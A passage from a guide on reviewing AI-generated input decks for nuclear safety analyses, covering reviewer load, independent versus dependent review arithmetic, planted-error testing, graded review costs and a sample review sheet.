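Reviewers also find fewer errors when they have too much to read. The best recent evidence comes from a software study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, in which He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

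By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written comment grew by a factor of about 1.7, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number he or she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers' capacity for careful review apparently stayed about the same, and the additional work received light review or none.

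This did not visibly harm the software. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, and the study can't show what share of errors reviewers found because nobody knew the total. The results therefore don't establish that much of the earlier review was unnecessary.

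The reassuring result is also the least likely to apply to a safety analysis. People use software every day and notice when it fails, but everyday use doesn't test a loss-of-coolant calculation, so an error that reviewers miss can remain in the input deck for years. An office that plans to produce three times as many decks should first work out who will review them.

### Two reviewers and the errors they leave

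Adding a second reviewer seems an obvious way to find more errors. Suppose a deck contains 200 numbers and 2% of them are wrong, which makes four errors on average. Two reviewers each find 80% of the errors, and neither knows what the other has done. On average, they leave

4 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.16 errors.

Now suppose that the second reviewer sees the first one's signature and reads less carefully, finding only 30% of the remaining errors. The two then leave

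4 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.56 errors.

| Review | Errors left on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98% |
| One reviewer | 0.80 | 55% |
| Two reviewers, the second relying on the first | 0.56 | 43% |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.16 | 15% |

The office pays for two reviews in both of the last two rows, but the second review adds much less when the second reviewer relies on the first. All the percentages are invented.

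Even reviewers who never speak to each other can miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 95% chance of finding each of three easy errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, and a 35% chance of finding the fourth, a plausible value from the wrong table. Each still finds 80% on average, but together they leave

3 × 0.05² + 0.65² = 0.43 errors,

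almost all of it due to the fourth error. Someone who calculates the quantity in a different way would probably help more than a third person who reads the deck like the first two.

Separate lists also allow a rough estimate of how many errors remain. If Ben finds 12 errors, his colleague Carla finds 10, and eight appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, which leaves about one. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both of them to find, and meaningless if Carla has seen Ben's list.

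An AI can be a useful extra reviewer, but several AIs are less diverse than several people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers with the help of 45 expert scientists. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Of the points that only the AIs raised, 81.8% were correct. The study did not plant known errors, so it doesn't show which mix of reviewers would find the most mistakes in a deck. The results do suggest that the first AI added to a human review would contribute more than a second or third.

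### Ways to organise the review

The evidence for most review designs is indirect:

| Design | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer finds the value before seeing the AI's | Clinicians and pilots follow wrong advice; no test on engineers | High per number |
| Full recalculation of governing numbers | Established engineering practice; no measured detection rate | Hours to days |
| Random sample of the other numbers | Statistical theory | Low |
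| Planted errors | Practice with deliberate failures reduces automation bias in pilots | Low, but needs another person |
| Links to sources, display of uncertainty | Sources make checking possible; explanations made no significant difference in medicine | Low once the software exists |
| Limit on numbers per day | Software reviewers with a double load gave more approvals without comment | More calendar time |
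| Rotation of reviewers | Only a plausible argument about habituation | New reviewers have to learn the plant |

**Finding the value first.** Stein recommends that, for safety-significant findings, a qualified reviewer form a view before seeing the AI's output. To check an input deck, Ben can read the flow area of the injection line from the drawing and enter 0.05 m² in a form. Software then compares his entry with the deck's value of 0.06 m², so he doesn't have to judge whether 0.06 looks reasonable. If the values differ, he should return to the drawing, because the medical studies show that people sometimes give up a correct answer when a computer disagrees. When no document gives the value, Ben can write down a rough range, but this will reveal only large errors.

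**Recalculating the governing numbers.** Governing numbers are those that could change whether the figure of merit meets its limit. To find them, the analyst should vary each entry by the size of a plausible mistake, not just within its tolerance, because a unit error can be far larger. Carla then recalculates these numbers from the source documents and does not look at the deck's results until she has her own.

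**Sampling the rest.** Suppose 20 of the 200 numbers in a deck are governing, and Ben checks 59 of the other 180 at random. If he finds no errors and has missed none in the sample, he can be 95% confident that no more than seven of the 180 are wrong. If four are wrong, there is still a 20% chance that the sample contains none of them, so a clean sample is weak evidence that the deck is good. A single error in the sample is a reason to check every value of the same kind or from the same source.

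**Planting errors** is the only design in the table that measures how well the reviewers are doing. Someone outside the review puts, say, 20 wrong values into a copy of the approved file, imitating mistakes that the tool has made before. If the reviewers find 16, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. Pooling the results of several decks narrows the interval, to about 71% to 87% if the reviewers find 80 out of 100.

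The reviewers report every error they find. The person who planted the errors then picks out the real ones and has them corrected in the master file, which never contained the planted ones. If the reviewers found 80% of the planted errors and eight real ones, about two real errors probably remain. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people who expect planted errors look harder and the real errors may be subtler than the planted ones.

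Stein suggests tracking the detection rate for planted errors over time, along with how often reviewers change the AI's output. Reviewers may make fewer changes because the tool has improved, but if their detection rate also falls, they have probably become less careful.

**Showing sources and uncertainty.** A link to the cited page saves the reviewer time on ordinary values. For governing values, the reviewer should receive the document library without the link, because a link to the wrong table would lead them to the same wrong number. The tool should also show assumptions and known limits next to the value. An explanation written by the AI does not replace a source. In the 2023 medical study, biased advice did about as much harm with explanations as without them.

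**Limiting the load and rotating reviewers.** Tracing 200 numbers at four minutes each takes more than 13 hours, so it makes sense to spread the work over several days. The limit should apply to the amount of work per day, because limiting the time per number would encourage quick approvals. Rotation could prevent one person from becoming too used to a tool, but a new reviewer may miss things that a specialist would notice, so it would be better to rotate among people who know the plant. Stein also recommends doing some reviews without AI, so that people keep the skill to judge its output.

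### Whether thorough review cancels the time saved

Critics of AI in licensing argue that careful review takes so long that the AI saves no time. Large savings in drafting time don't disprove this. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that an AI tool cut the time needed to draft applications for drug trials by about 97%. Suppose a document normally takes 100 hours to draft and 100 hours to review. A 97% saving on the draft reduces the total from 200 hours to 103. If the review then takes twice as long because reviewers trust the draft less, the total rises to 203 hours, slightly more than without the AI. The Idaho analysts' estimate of a 50% saving on the gpt-4o chapter is equally hard to interpret without a measured review time.

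The usual reply is that reviewers can put more effort into checking calculations where a mistake would have worse consequences. Appendix B partly supports this, because it requires control of the quality of structures, systems and components "to an extent consistent with their importance to safety". Stein would reserve fully independent checks for findings that affect the safety case.

For the deck with 200 numbers, two complete checks at four minutes per number take about 27 hours. In a graded review, Ben and Carla each find the 20 governing values without links, which takes 5.3 hours in total at eight minutes per value. Checking a sample of 59 other values takes 3.9 hours. With four hours for hand calculations and one for planting errors, the graded review takes about 14 hours, roughly half as long as two complete checks. These times are guesses, and an office should replace them with its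 own.

If each reviewer independently finds 80% of errors, both plans leave an average of 0.016 errors among the governing values, or about one error per 60 decks. The graded review saves time but leaves about 2.7 errors in the whole deck, compared with 0.16 after two complete checks. The additional errors are in the other 180 values.

Graded review is reasonable only if the analyst has identified the governing values correctly and the remaining errors can't add up to a large effect. If the margin is only 10 °C, nearly every value may be governing, and graded review takes almost as long as complete review. The critics may well be right about such a deck. If the margin is 200 °C and the list of governing values is short, graded review is much more likely to save time.

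### A review sheet for one input deck

The review needs a written record. Appendix B requires inspection and test records to show who made the observation, the type of observation, the result, whether it was acceptable, and the action taken on any deficiency. The same items work well for reviewing an input deck. For human error analysis, Hildebrandt proposes that a reviewer accept an item, reject it, request a source, or mark it as a matter of expert judgment and give the reason. The deck should not go into the safety analysis while any item is rejected or waiting for a source.

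Each real error is also useful for testing the tool. Hildebrandt recommends keeping a set of cases with known traps and running them whenever someone changes the prompt. One trap is to omit a page the agent needs and see whether it reports the gap.

The sheet below is for an invented deck. Anna is its author, and Ben and Carla, who had no part in preparing it, are the reviewers. Dev planted ten errors in the review copy. The top of the sheet records their names, the date, the deck's checksum, and the versions of the language model and the prompt.

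| Check | Who and how | Result | Decision and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Ben compares their revisions with the plant's register | One pump curve is out of date | Source requested; Anna obtains the current curve and updates the file |
| Completeness | Carla lists the required components from the plant diagrams before opening the deck | One check valve is missing | Rejected; Anna adds it |
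| 20 governing values | Ben and Carla each find them in the documents, without links or contact; software compares | Injection line area is 0.05 m² on the drawing and 0.06 m² in the deck | Rejected; Anna corrects it, and Ben rechecks every value from that drawing |
| Assumed values | Ben reads each one and the reason for it | Pipe roughness of 0.045 mm has no plant source | Expert judgment; trial runs with 0.02 and 0.15 mm changed the peak temperature by only 2 °C |
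| 180 other values | Ben checks 59 that software chose at random | One length in feet has the label "metres" | Rejected; Anna corrects it, and Ben checks all lengths from that table |
| Hand calculations | Carla works out coolant volume, loop heights, energy balance and pressure drop from the documents | All agree with the corrected deck within the tolerances set beforehand | Accepted |
| Planted errors | Dev compares the findings with his list | Reviewers found eight of ten; both missed errors were loss coefficients | Carla traces every loss coefficient to its source |
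| Final deck | Software rebuilds the deck from the corrected master file and compares the two | No differences and no planted values | Accepted |
| Sign-off | Ben and Carla each state what they checked personally and what they still doubt | Carla doubts the age of one valve test | Accepted; Anna adds the doubt to the list of assumptions |
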